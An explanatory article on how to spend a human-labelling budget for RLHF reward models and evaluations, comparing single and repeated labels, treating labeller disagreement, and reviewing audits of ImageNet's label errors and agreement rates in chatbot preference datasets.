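A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group of like-minded people. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who go to different restaurants because they can't agree on dinner. They worry that it might divide people unnecessarily, and it doesn't work where everyone has to share one system. Finding the groups also takes more than one comparison from each person. If everyone gives a single label and the votes split evenly, the labellers could be indifferent or belong to two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases.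 Unlike ImageNet, which needed several people to label the same picture, this approach needs each person to label several pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it learn a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where labels conflict. They tested it on data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Using the bottom of the learned range as the score cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is good evidence that conflicting labels can contain useful information, although these labels conflicted because the labellers had different instructions, not different values.

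### Questions that do have right answers

If most people believe the false story about green mucus, respecting every label doesn't help, because vote shares still favour the false answer and a jury that represents the public would choose it too. Vote shares also preserve misclicks. If labellers choose the correct answer 80% of the time and err at random otherwise, single labels or vote shares give it a lead of 1.39 points, while majority votes of three labellers raise the lead to 2.15. Majority votes exaggerate the majority's view, which is what a developer wants when the minority labels are misclicks.

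Most people who defend disagreement as information accept that some of it is error. Conitzer and colleagues expect that asking a wider range of people will generally make feedback about facts more accurate. Kraus and Kroll criticise the idea that every label is equally valid, because even the most subjective task has some careless answers. They place tasks on a scale. Tasks with an observable answer, such as counting the words in a document, are at one end, and disagreement about them is noise. Tasks that draw on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, are at the other end, and much of the disagreement about them is worth keeping. Image classification falls in between, since the guidelines can define the categories well but some pictures are still ambiguous.

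Comparisons of chatbot answers don't fit anywhere on that scale, because they mix facts with taste. Coyne recommends separating the two. For the person with a cold, labellers who know some medicine could say whether either answer contains a false claim, and a majority vote would be a reasonable way to combine their labels. The developer could set the tone itself, or ask a representative group and keep the vote shares. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh a false sentence against a kind one. Coyne leaves that open, but suggests asking here, too, whether the decision belongs to the designers, to people with evidence or to representatives of the public.

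## The view that new items are worth more than repeated labels

A developer who pays three people to judge the same pair of chatbot answers could instead pay them to judge three different pairs. People who prefer new pairs accept that single labels are wrong more often, but they argue that a reward model learns from all its labels together, so random errors on different pairs largely cancel out during training and there is little need for a vote on each pair.

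### How many people label each comparison

Collecting one label per item goes back to early RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and recorded one judgment per pair. They used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. New clips cost almost nothing because the program produced them during training. Labels were also cheap, at about $36 for 5,000 if the contractors earned the US minimum wage.

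Christiano and colleagues used a formula that allows for labeling mistakes, instead of repeating labels to remove the mistakes. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of choosing the better clip never rises above 95%, however large the gap in scores. This keeps one misclick on an obvious pair from changing the scores too much.

OpenAI's next large project trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the team usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. It did so knowing that a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the majority view of three labellers who had judged the same pair.

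Independent mistakes would produce almost the same improvement. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which, by the method we used to find Ann's accuracy, implies that each was right about 83% of the time. If the researchers were equally accurate, a majority vote of three labellers should agree with them 78% of the time. The team therefore chose to spend its money on more comparisons even though voting worked about as well as the theory predicts.

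In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that most comparisons had a label from only one contractor "for cost reasons". They collected more comparisons from each contractor by asking for rankings of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, but these are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. It did much better when they processed all the comparisons from each ranking together.

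Single labels still looked normal to researchers in late 2025, though practice varied across 2025 and 2026. *ResponseRank* (2025) started with four labels for every comparison, two from experts and two from crowd workers, and kept one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments of every answer, which ruled out many public datasets. At NVIDIA, by contrast, Wang and colleagues used three to five labellers per comparison. The practitioners' guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends three, at $2 to $5 per comparison. None of these sources documents what the companies behind the most popular chatbots do now.

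### What 30,000 labels can buy

Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels from people who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Labeling 30,000 comparisons once each leaves about 6,000 wrong labels. If the developer instead labels 10,000 comparisons three times each and takes the majority label, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which leaves about 1,040 wrong labels.

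A rough rule from learning theory makes the two datasets comparable. A label that is right with probability p is worth (2p − 1)² of a perfect label. In training, each wrong label cancels a right one, so labels that are 80% accurate push the model in the right direction only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times as hard as perfect labels, while the random variation stays about the same size. Collecting more labels reduces that variation only in proportion to the square root of their number, so it takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, of these labels to replace one perfect label.

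- One label each: 30,000 × (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 10,800
- Three labels each: 10,000 × (2 × 0.896 − 1)² = 6,270

For the same money, single labels are worth 72% more than majorities of three. They are still worth more when the labellers are less accurate. As accuracy falls towards 50%, a majority of three becomes worth up to 2.25 times as much as a single label, but it costs three times as much.

Discarding disputed comparisons makes the repeated labels look even worse by this measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends dropping any pair with less than 70% agreement, and a two-to-one vote among three labellers is only 67%. The developer would keep the 5,200 unanimous comparisons, worth about 4,900 perfect labels, and discard all the labels it had paid for on the other 4,800.

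The calculation so far leaves out the cost of making the comparisons. If making a new comparison costs as much as c labels, the total cost per comparison is equivalent to c + 1 labels when it is labeled once and c + 3 when it is labeled three times.

| Cost of making a comparison, in labels | Value with one label each | Value with three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,800 | 6,270 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 4,700 |
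| 1.7 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,350 |

Labelling each comparison three times is better than labelling more comparisons once if making a new comparison costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. If a label costs $3, that threshold is about $5. The threshold is higher for better labellers (about 4.1 labels at 90% accuracy) and lower for worse ones (0.7 at 60%). Two ordinary chatbot answers cost far less than $5, but a doctor might charge more than that to write one realistic medical question, and the computer time to run an AI agent for several hours might also cost more.

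The calculation assumes that every question has a right answer, that all labellers are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. If labellers shared errors, the second and third labels would add less information, which favours single labels, but the labels on new comparisons would contain such errors too.

This view's most doubtful assumption is that a model learns as much from the thirty-thousandth comparison as from the first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. But a reward model trained on 290,000 checked comparisons beat the previous best open one, which was almost nine times its size. The number of unchecked comparisons was a poor guide to their value, perhaps because their labels were little better than chance or because they contained little new information.

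### Experiments with a fixed budget

Researchers studied this trade-off before RLHF existed, mostly with pictures. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar summarise two earlier results in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017). Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis concluded in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that the value of repeated labelling depends on what a new item costs relative to a label. A 2014 paper by Ipeirotis and others found repetition useful only when labellers' accuracy is below a threshold.

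Khetan and colleagues think these results underrate single labels, because the earlier work didn't use the trained model to judge the labellers. With only one label per item, labellers can't disagree, so Dawid and Skene's method rates them all as perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead train a classifier on the raw labels, estimate each labeller's reliability from how often they agree with it, and then retrain it, giving more weight to labels from reliable people. This works if each person has labelled enough items and the developer has recorded who gave which label.

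They proved that, for yes-or-no questions with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best guarantee on the error if labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The labellers in our example, at 80%, are just below that threshold. But the guarantee is cautious, and single labels also did better in experiments with much less accurate labellers.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 100 simulated labellers. About a fifth of the labellers were always right and the rest chose a category at random, so only 28% of labels were right on average. With the total number of labels fixed, the new method did best with one label per picture, but results with Dawid and Skene's weights improved as the number of labels per picture rose from one to five. The advantage of single labels therefore depended on having a way to identify the labellers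 who chose at random without repeated labels.

The same method also did best with one label per picture on ImageNet, when Khetan and colleagues divided 1.2 million simulated labels in different ways, with up to nine per picture. Their test on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each show several objects, is more convincing because it used labels from real crowd workers. They divided 35,000 sets of labels, with between one and seven sets per picture, and the method again did best with one.

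Shimizu and Wakabayashi looked for conditions under which repeated labels would work better than new items. They simulated labellers of different accuracy and tried 1, 5, 20 and 50 labels per picture. Single labels gave the best result in every test on pictures, but the advantage shrank when the labellers were less accurate or the budget was larger. With 60,000 labels for handwritten digits and only 30% of the labels correct, single and repeated labels performed almost equally well. This would be expected if new items gradually lose their value.

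Their one exception is probably the experiment closest to RLHF. When they trained a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, single labels had no clear advantage. The classifier may have needed fewer examples because it started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Reward models also start from a trained language model. None of these experiments used comparisons of chatbot answers, so it isn't clear that the results for pictures carry over to RLHF.

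### Keeping the three labels separate

All the calculations with 10,000 comparisons reduced each set of three labels to one. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies what happens if the developer trains on every label instead. In its model, each item has a score, and labellers are more likely to disagree when the score is close to zero. With the paper's main formula, this is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, where the score is the gap in quality between two answers.

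If that formula is correct, the error depends only on the total number of labels, so 10,000 comparisons with three labels each are as good as 30,000 with one. A majority vote uses the same labels less efficiently because its benefit grows with the square root of the number of labellers. Three labels are then worth roughly 1.7 single ones.

The earlier calculation gave a different result because we assumed that everyone is right 80% of the time on every question, so a split vote shows only that somebody made a mistake. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a split vote is also evidence that the two answers are close in quality, and the reward model can learn from that. A majority label discards that evidence, so the resulting scores are too far apart, as they were for short and long answers.

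The result holds only when items far outnumber the parameters to be learned, which is hard to guarantee for a reward model with billions of them. It also requires the right formula for how people disagree. If the formula is wrong, adding separate labels eventually stops improving the model's choices, while majority votes continue to improve them. Cheng and colleagues therefore see some practical value in voting when nobody can model the disagreement properly. In their experiments, on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, training on all the labels gave fewer errors and more realistic probabilities than training on majority votes.

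The summarisation team also found evidence against discarding labels. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help either. Filtering out disputed comparisons did improve NVIDIA's results, but only by about a point.

### Labels for testing a model

Developers also use labels to test models, and the best way to spend a labeling budget can be different for that purpose. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked how many labels it takes to show reliably that one model is better than another. They compared labeling many items a few times each (the "forest") with labeling a few items many times each (the "tree"). Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty of Google, presented the work to a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*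 (March 2026).

The team built a simulator from real labels, including toxicity judgments of 107,620 social media comments and safety judgments of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people. The simulator generated labels and the outputs of two models, one worse by design. The team then varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000, and the number per item from 1 to 500, to see when a statistical test would detect the difference between the models.

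The answer depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is how often a model's output matches the majority label. Total variation is how far the model's predicted split of opinion is from the actual split, so if 70% of people call a comment toxic and the model predicts 60%, it is off by 0.1. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget.

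| Data | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Labelling more items was nearly always better than collecting more labels per item when the goal was to match the majority label. But Korn and Welty advise that developers often need more than ten labellers per item to capture the range of opinion, and they consider the usual one to five too few.

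The numbers for total variation need some caution. A budget of 1,000 labels at 120 per comment covers only eight comments, and few developers would trust a test that small, whatever the statistics say. One of the team's simulations with 2,500 toxicity labels also makes the advice look less simple:

| Labels per comment | Comments | Better model wins on accuracy | Better model wins on total variation |
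|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Even on total variation, one label per comment did about as well as 250, and five did worse than either. A developer who copies the popular version of ImageNet's method, which collects three labels for every item, could have too few items to measure accuracy well and too few labels per item to measure opinion.

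In other research on testing, the better choice also depends on the measure. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used real ratings and got more stable rankings from rating a set of documents once than from rating half of them twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item gave more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for the habits people carry from one item to the next raised the best number of labellers from 40 to 100 on the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments.

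Pandita and colleagues say they haven't confirmed their results with newly collected labels because their laboratory couldn't afford to. They also didn't study training. Their results suggest spreading labels over many comparisons when testing whether a reward model picks the majority's favourite answer. Testing whether the model predicts that 40% of people like longer answers requires many people to judge each pair.

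### Repeating only some of the labels

A developer may be able to train a good enough reward model on single labels and still not know how good the labels are. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had trained them 72% of the time. They also had some repeated labels, which showed that two labellers agreed 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. Without that comparison, 72% would have seemed mediocre. They acknowledge that more repeated labels could have shown where their contractors disagreed and where one model was unlikely to suit them all.

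A developer can measure agreement by repeating only some of the items. In the summarisation project, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. In our example, a developer could have three people label 1,000 comparisons and use the other 27,000 labels on new ones. This would reduce the value for training by 4%, from 10,800 to about 10,350, but the developer would know the agreement rate to within about two percentage points.

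A shared pool measures the errors but corrects very few of them. To correct more of them efficiently, the developer can repeat labels only where the first ones are doubtful, as ImageNet did when it collected more votes on harder pictures. By the same arithmetic, a label on a new comparison adds 0.36 of a perfect label, while a second label on an ordinary comparison adds only about 0.17, even if the developer gives less weight to pairs where the two labels conflict. But if the developer has reason to think the first label is no better than a coin toss, that label adds nothing, and a second label adds the full 0.36 without requiring a new comparison.

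With only one label per comparison, a developer can't use disagreement between labelers to find doubtful labels and needs another signal. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose new pairs of clips for people to compare based on where the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. A developer could use a similar signal to choose pairs for a second label, for instance where the reward model's confident prediction contradicts the first label. The checks in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest that such labels are often wrong, at least when the reward models are good. But this method won't flag a mistake that the reward model has learned from its labels, such as the story about green mucus.

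## Which errors survived ImageNet's voting

ImageNet is useful for studying what repeated labelling misses, because researchers have since rechecked many of its labels. They have mostly checked the validation set, 50,000 pictures from the annual contest that people use to test object-recognition programs. Each picture is labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and workers had approved each label by a convincing vote. In the most thorough check so far, about one label in eight was wrong. Most of these errors would probably have remained however many more workers voted, because the question workers were asked made the wrong label look right.

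### What the audits found

Van Horn and others, with help from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, estimated in 2015 that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird pictures were in the wrong category, according to *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists check the validation set's 13,450 pictures of wild animals and found that 12% had the wrong label. In some categories, more than 90% did.

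Checking all the categories is harder because nobody can keep 1,000 in mind. Most audits therefore use programs to suggest a few labels for each picture and ask people which ones fit. Three members of Shankar's team spent three months reviewing every label that 72 programs had suggested for 40,683 pictures, 20,000 of them from the validation set. The team wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds. They found that 18.2% of the validation pictures had more than one correct label.

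In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the original label without asking anyone whenever the programs all agreed with it. This settled half of the pictures, but it would have missed any mistake the programs had learned from ImageNet. Five crowd workers judged each of the other 24,889 pictures, answering yes, no or maybe to up to eight labels shown side by side. The team combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method, which worked better than a majority vote. No label survived for 3,163 pictures. For 90% of the rest, the accepted labels included the original one.

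*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a check of 5,440 pictures from ImageNet's validation set. To save money, the researchers checked only the pictures whose labels a program had flagged as most doubtful. For each picture, five Mechanical Turk workers said whether it showed the original label, the program's suggestion, both or neither. Fewer than three workers chose the original label alone for 2,916 pictures, or 6% of the validation set. Experts then reviewed 1,000 pictures that the program had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of them, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. This estimate includes pictures where both labels fit. If we count only those where the original label doesn't fit, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

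*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) describes the most thorough audit, ReImageNet. Seven specially trained people relabelled all 50,000 pictures. They worked through related categories together, and studied the pictures and wrote a definition of each category before labelling anything. They then drew a box around every object that stood out at first glance and belonged to one of the 1,000 categories, with suggestions from AI models. They found that 33.3% of the pictures had more than one valid label. The original label was wrong on about 12%, including the 3.8% that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

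Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked crowd workers to choose labels for 10,000 pictures, in an experiment that also explains many of the errors. Volkov and colleagues give counts for several earlier audits, which make it possible to compare error rates:

| Audit | Judges | Validation pictures | Original label wrong, or no valid label | More than one valid label |
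|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 3 trained people | 20,000 | 4.5% | 18% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 7 trained people | 50,000 | 12% | 33% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 5 crowd workers per picture | 50,000 (half by programs alone) | 16% | 15% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9 crowd workers per picture | 10,000 | 18% | 22% |

Audits by crowd workers give the highest error rates, but some of the errors they count are probably the workers' own mistakes. A worker who can't tell two terriers apart will often reject a correct label. Shankar and colleagues consider ImageNet's dog labels good, because they come from descriptions often written by the dog's owner. Their own error estimate of 4.5% may be too low, though, because they judged each suggested label separately and could accept as many as they liked, which makes it easy to be lenient.

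The audits also disagree about individual pictures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with Beyer and colleagues' labels and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of pictures. Much of that agreement could be chance, since most labels are right. Guo's count treats duplicate categories as one and leaves out pictures the labellers were unsure about. On that count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues' audit. Together, these figures imply that both audits mark the label wrong on only about 6% of pictures. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.4. An overall error rate near 10% is therefore more credible than either audit's judgment of a particular picture.

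### A question that suggested its answer

ImageNet's workers could only accept or reject the category a search had proposed, and they didn't know what the other categories were. Tsipras and colleagues argue that this made the question a leading one. ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier, including the American Staffordshire terrier and the Staffordshire bull terrier. A worker who saw a Staffordshire bull terrier under the heading "American Staffordshire terrier" had little reason to reject it.

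To test this, they took ten validation pictures from each category and collected about 14 possible labels for each picture, mostly from programs. They then asked new workers on Mechanical Turk ImageNet's original question about each possible label. Each worker saw a label with 48 pictures and clicked on those that fitted. Nine workers judged each picture-label pair.

The workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's for nearly 40% of the pictures, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Some of these pictures showed several objects, so more than one label could be right. But workers also often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, for pictures in which they saw only one object.

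The team then showed a new group of workers the leading labels for a picture together and asked them to choose one for each object. These workers chose far fewer labels. Many people could evidently tell the categories apart once they knew there was a choice.

The results were much the same when Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with five of the nine workers.

To see why, suppose a search for "American Staffordshire terrier" finds 300 correct pictures, 60 of Staffordshire bull terriers and hundreds of other things. The workers easily remove the unrelated pictures, but 80% of the workers say yes to a picture of either breed.

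| | Correct breed | Wrong breed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before voting | 300 | 60 | 17% |
| After a majority vote of three | 269 | 54 | 17% |
| After a majority vote of seven | 290 | 58 | 17% |

Voting removes the irrelevant pictures, which are most of what a search engine returns, but does not reduce the search engine's mix-ups between dog breeds. More wrong pictures get through with seven votes than with three. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that in cases like this, the image search largely determined ImageNet's labels and the workers merely approved them. This would also explain how ImageNet can have good labels for dogs that its workers couldn't recognise.

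Some errors survived even though workers didn't need expertise to catch them. Beyer and colleagues found a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Nearly everyone knows what a school bus is, and workers could easily have chosen the right label if they had seen both.

Northcutt and colleagues' results support this. Their workers came from the same website as ImageNet's and had no special training, but they could choose between two labels. A majority preferred the program's label on 1,428 pictures and rejected both labels on 293. Together, these pictures make up 3.4% of the validation set, though the workers saw only about a tenth of it.

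Offering two labels can also mislead people. On flagged pictures judged by both workers and experts, workers chose the program's label 25% of the time and experts 18%. Experts said "neither" more often (11% against 6%). Northcutt and colleagues also found some wrong corrections that all five workers had supported.

Comparisons of chatbot answers have this second problem. If both answers say that antibiotics will clear up green mucus, labellers who know better must still choose A or B. One answer will win the vote, and the label won't record that both were false unless the developer also asks whether each answer is acceptable.

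### Pictures that won by luck

Too few votes cause a different kind of error, which extra votes do fix. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by closely following ImageNet's procedure. They had about ten workers judge each picture, and chose new pictures with the same share of yes votes as the old ones. Programs nevertheless scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of the difference came from random variation in the votes.

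Suppose there are 1,000 candidate pictures for a category. A hundred are clear, and 90% of people would say yes to them. The other 900 are doubtful, and only half of people would say yes. If three workers judge each picture and we keep only those with three yes votes, then

- clear pictures kept: 100 × 0.9³ = 73
- doubtful pictures kept: 900 × 0.5³ = 113

About 60% of the pictures we keep are doubtful, although all have perfect scores. If three new people judged the same pictures, only 66% of their votes would be yes. We chose the pictures because of their first votes, and with so many doubtful candidates, many got perfect scores by chance, even though the votes weren't biased.

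If we required all ten of ten workers to vote yes, we would keep 35 clear pictures and only about one doubtful one. This nearly eliminates doubtful pictures that get through by luck, but it also throws away two thirds of the clear ones.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture in ImageNet-V2 and in a sample of the original validation set. In the earlier measurements, the new pictures had a slightly higher share of yes votes than the old ones (73% against 71%), but in the new votes their share was lower (80.7% against 85.2%). The candidates for the new set included many doubtful pictures, whereas the old pictures had already survived one round of voting, so a new picture's high score was more likely to be luck. When they rebuilt the new set using only five votes per picture, programs did even worse on it. After correcting for the bias, they could explain all but 3.6 points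 of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

ImageNet's confidence table partly allows for this effect, because the pilot votes behind it covered both good and bad candidate images. A fixed rule of three labels doesn't allow for it, so a developer who keeps only the chatbot comparisons on which three labellers agree needs new labels to find out how much people really agree about them.

### Which errors more votes would have caught

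The errors that survived fall into roughly four kinds, and only one is the kind that voting is good at.

| Kind of error | Example | Would more votes help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | A sidewinder with the label "Saharan horned viper" | No | Someone who knows snakes |
| Overlapping categories | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate categories | No | Merging or redefining them |
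| Several objects | A wedding scene with the label "picket fence" | No | Asking what else is in the picture |
| Slips | A suspension bridge with the label "pier" | Usually | More votes |

An expert label can take a lot of work. The two snake species look almost identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues determined which one was pictured with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

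Even trained people share this kind of error. In a test of 2,000 pictures, Shankar and colleagues' five labellers each got between 91% and 97% right, but all five were wrong on the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance of even one such picture would have been about one in 2,000. They were nearly always right on pictures of objects. Training did help, as the team corrected 239 of its earlier labels for the test pictures when it reviewed them after studying the categories further. Volkov and colleagues cite Van Horn's finding that in narrow categories one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

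When categories overlap, voters have no single right answer to find. ImageNet has a category called "tusker" for any animal with tusks, so an African elephant can correctly belong to two categories. It also has both "laptop" and "notebook", and Tsipras and colleagues found that ImageNet had given workers overlapping Wikipedia links for the two. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) merged overlapping categories before reviewing the best programs' remaining mistakes. According to Guo, about half of these turned out not to be mistakes.

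Pictures with several objects are a milder problem, because the label is usually true but incomplete. Volkov and colleagues gave more than one label to 16,666 pictures, and 15,279 of these did show the object named in the original label. But the original label may not be the one most people would choose. Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 pictures with several objects, and on 650 of them most workers thought the main object was something other than the labeled one. For example, pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent. Asking more workers whether the helmet is there would only confirm that it is.

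Slips are the remaining kind of error. Tsipras and colleagues found 150 pictures out of 10,000 for which no worker accepted the original label. More votes would almost certainly have removed these pictures. They make up 1.5% of the pictures, which amounts to about an eighth of the errors in ReImageNet. The real share of slips is probably larger, since more votes would also have removed pictures that most but not all workers rejected. But it would have to be several times larger for slips to account for most of the errors.

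### From 99.7% right to 12% wrong

ImageNet's makers found in 2009 that 99.7% of the pictures they checked were in the right category. Volkov and colleagues found that 12% of the labels they checked were wrong. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different things.

The 2009 check covered only mammals and vehicles, but the validation set covers all 1,000 contest categories, including 118 dog breeds and several that are near-duplicates.

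The two groups of judges also answered different questions. The 2009 judges said whether each picture belonged in its assigned synset, much as the original workers had. A label such as "American Staffordshire terrier" that seemed plausible the first time would probably seem plausible again. The later team had to identify the objects on their own, after studying the categories that people confuse.

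Definitions can also raise or lower the error rate. The original workers could accept an object in a cluttered scene, while Volkov and colleagues labelled only what stood out at first glance, so a correct label for a small object in the background could now count as wrong. But they also preferred to redefine a category if its name didn't match its pictures, so fewer labels counted as wrong than would have under the dictionary's definitions. For example, most of the pictures in the category for ears of grain show corn, and "tiger cat" includes tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and actual tigers.

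Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes. The question labellers are asked probably matters most, since Tsipras and colleagues got very different answers about the same pictures by changing it. A developer who checks human feedback by giving a second group of labellers the same instructions and the same two answers can therefore get reassuring results and still miss the errors both groups share.

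ReImageNet relied less on voting than on preparation and discussion. Volkov and colleagues gave some sets of pictures to several people without telling them the sets were shared, but used the results mainly to correct individual labellers and find gaps in the instructions. They expected to write reliable guidelines in advance but had to keep revising them as labellers found new problems. They acknowledge that their method has its own shared errors. If a definition is wrong, every label that depends on it will be wrong, and none of the seven was an expert on wildlife. Volkov and colleagues are still checking the labels.

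### What programs learned from the labels

A program trained on ImageNet can learn biases in how the images were labelled as well as what things look like. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually show a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own ImageNet categories. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a program choosing at random among the correct labels for these pictures would match ImageNet's label 30% of the time. The best programs matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which correct label was likely to be ImageNet's.

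They can learn mistakes in the same way. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 programs on the pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large program, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller program, went from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from the method. The researchers had used ResNet-50 to pick out doubtful pictures and suggest corrections, which gives an advantage to similar programs such as ResNet-18. On the validation set as a whole, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

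Removing pictures with doubtful labels from the training data can make models more accurate. Beyer and colleagues checked ImageNet's training pictures with one of their best models and dropped the roughly 10% whose labels conflicted with its predictions. Other models trained on the remaining pictures were 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate, with the largest gains after long training. These gains are modest, but they are some evidence that models can't simply learn to ignore wrong labels.

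Errors in the validation set also reach later tests. When programs get too good at a test, researchers often make a harder one from the items the programs still get wrong. Those items can include mislabelled pictures, because a program that correctly answers "school bus" is marked wrong if the label is "passenger car". Guo's November 2026 study found 1,892 validation pictures that 66 programs trained on ImageNet all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind researchers would want in a harder test.

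ImageNet-Hard, a published test made in this way, has the same problem. According to ReImageNet's labels, 32% of the pictures ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. But correcting the answers changed the best program's score by only about one point and moved none of the top ten programs by more than two places.

The evidence on another hard test, ImageNet-A, is mixed. Volkov and colleagues estimate that errors are 5.8 times as common there as in ImageNet, but their comparison covers only pictures on which two particular AI models agree. Guo had one person label a sample without seeing the original labels, and found about 10% wrong, which is no worse than ImageNet. Programs selected the difficult pictures for ImageNet-A, and people then kept the clear ones with a single object, which may have removed many of the wrong labels.

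An expert could use the same selection to find errors by reviewing the pictures that programs get wrong. By Guo's figures, the 1,892 pictures that all 66 programs got wrong contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. The same figures show that the answer from a single program, ResNet-50, differs from the label on a quarter of all pictures, and 28% of those labels are wrong. Reviewing that quarter would find about six in ten of the errors. It would miss the rest because ResNet-50 gives the same wrong answer as the label.

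## How much disagreement over AI answers is error

The people who audited ImageNet could spot a wrong label by looking at the photograph. Many chatbot comparisons offer nothing similar to check, so researchers have to estimate from the labels themselves how much of the disagreement is error, and their estimates vary widely. When people are asked the same question again, they contradict themselves roughly a quarter to a third of the time. This inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement between people, but some differences persist when researchers repeat the question.

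### How often labellers agree

The highest agreement figures come from datasets whose makers had already removed much of the disagreement. The table gives kappa for four sets of chatbot answers, weighted to penalise large differences more heavily.

| Dataset | Year | What labellers did | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Compared two answers | not reported | 0.89 |
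| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Compared two answers | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Rated two answers separately | 0.39 | – |
| MultiPref | 2024 | Compared two answers | 0.27 | – |

Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement in the 2025 dataset to strict recruitment of labellers as well as filtering. But in HelpSteer2-Preference, where they report agreement before and after filtering, the rise from 0.49 to 0.88 came entirely from discarding labels and pairs. The two lowest figures are from *Diverging Preferences*, which used the unfiltered labels.

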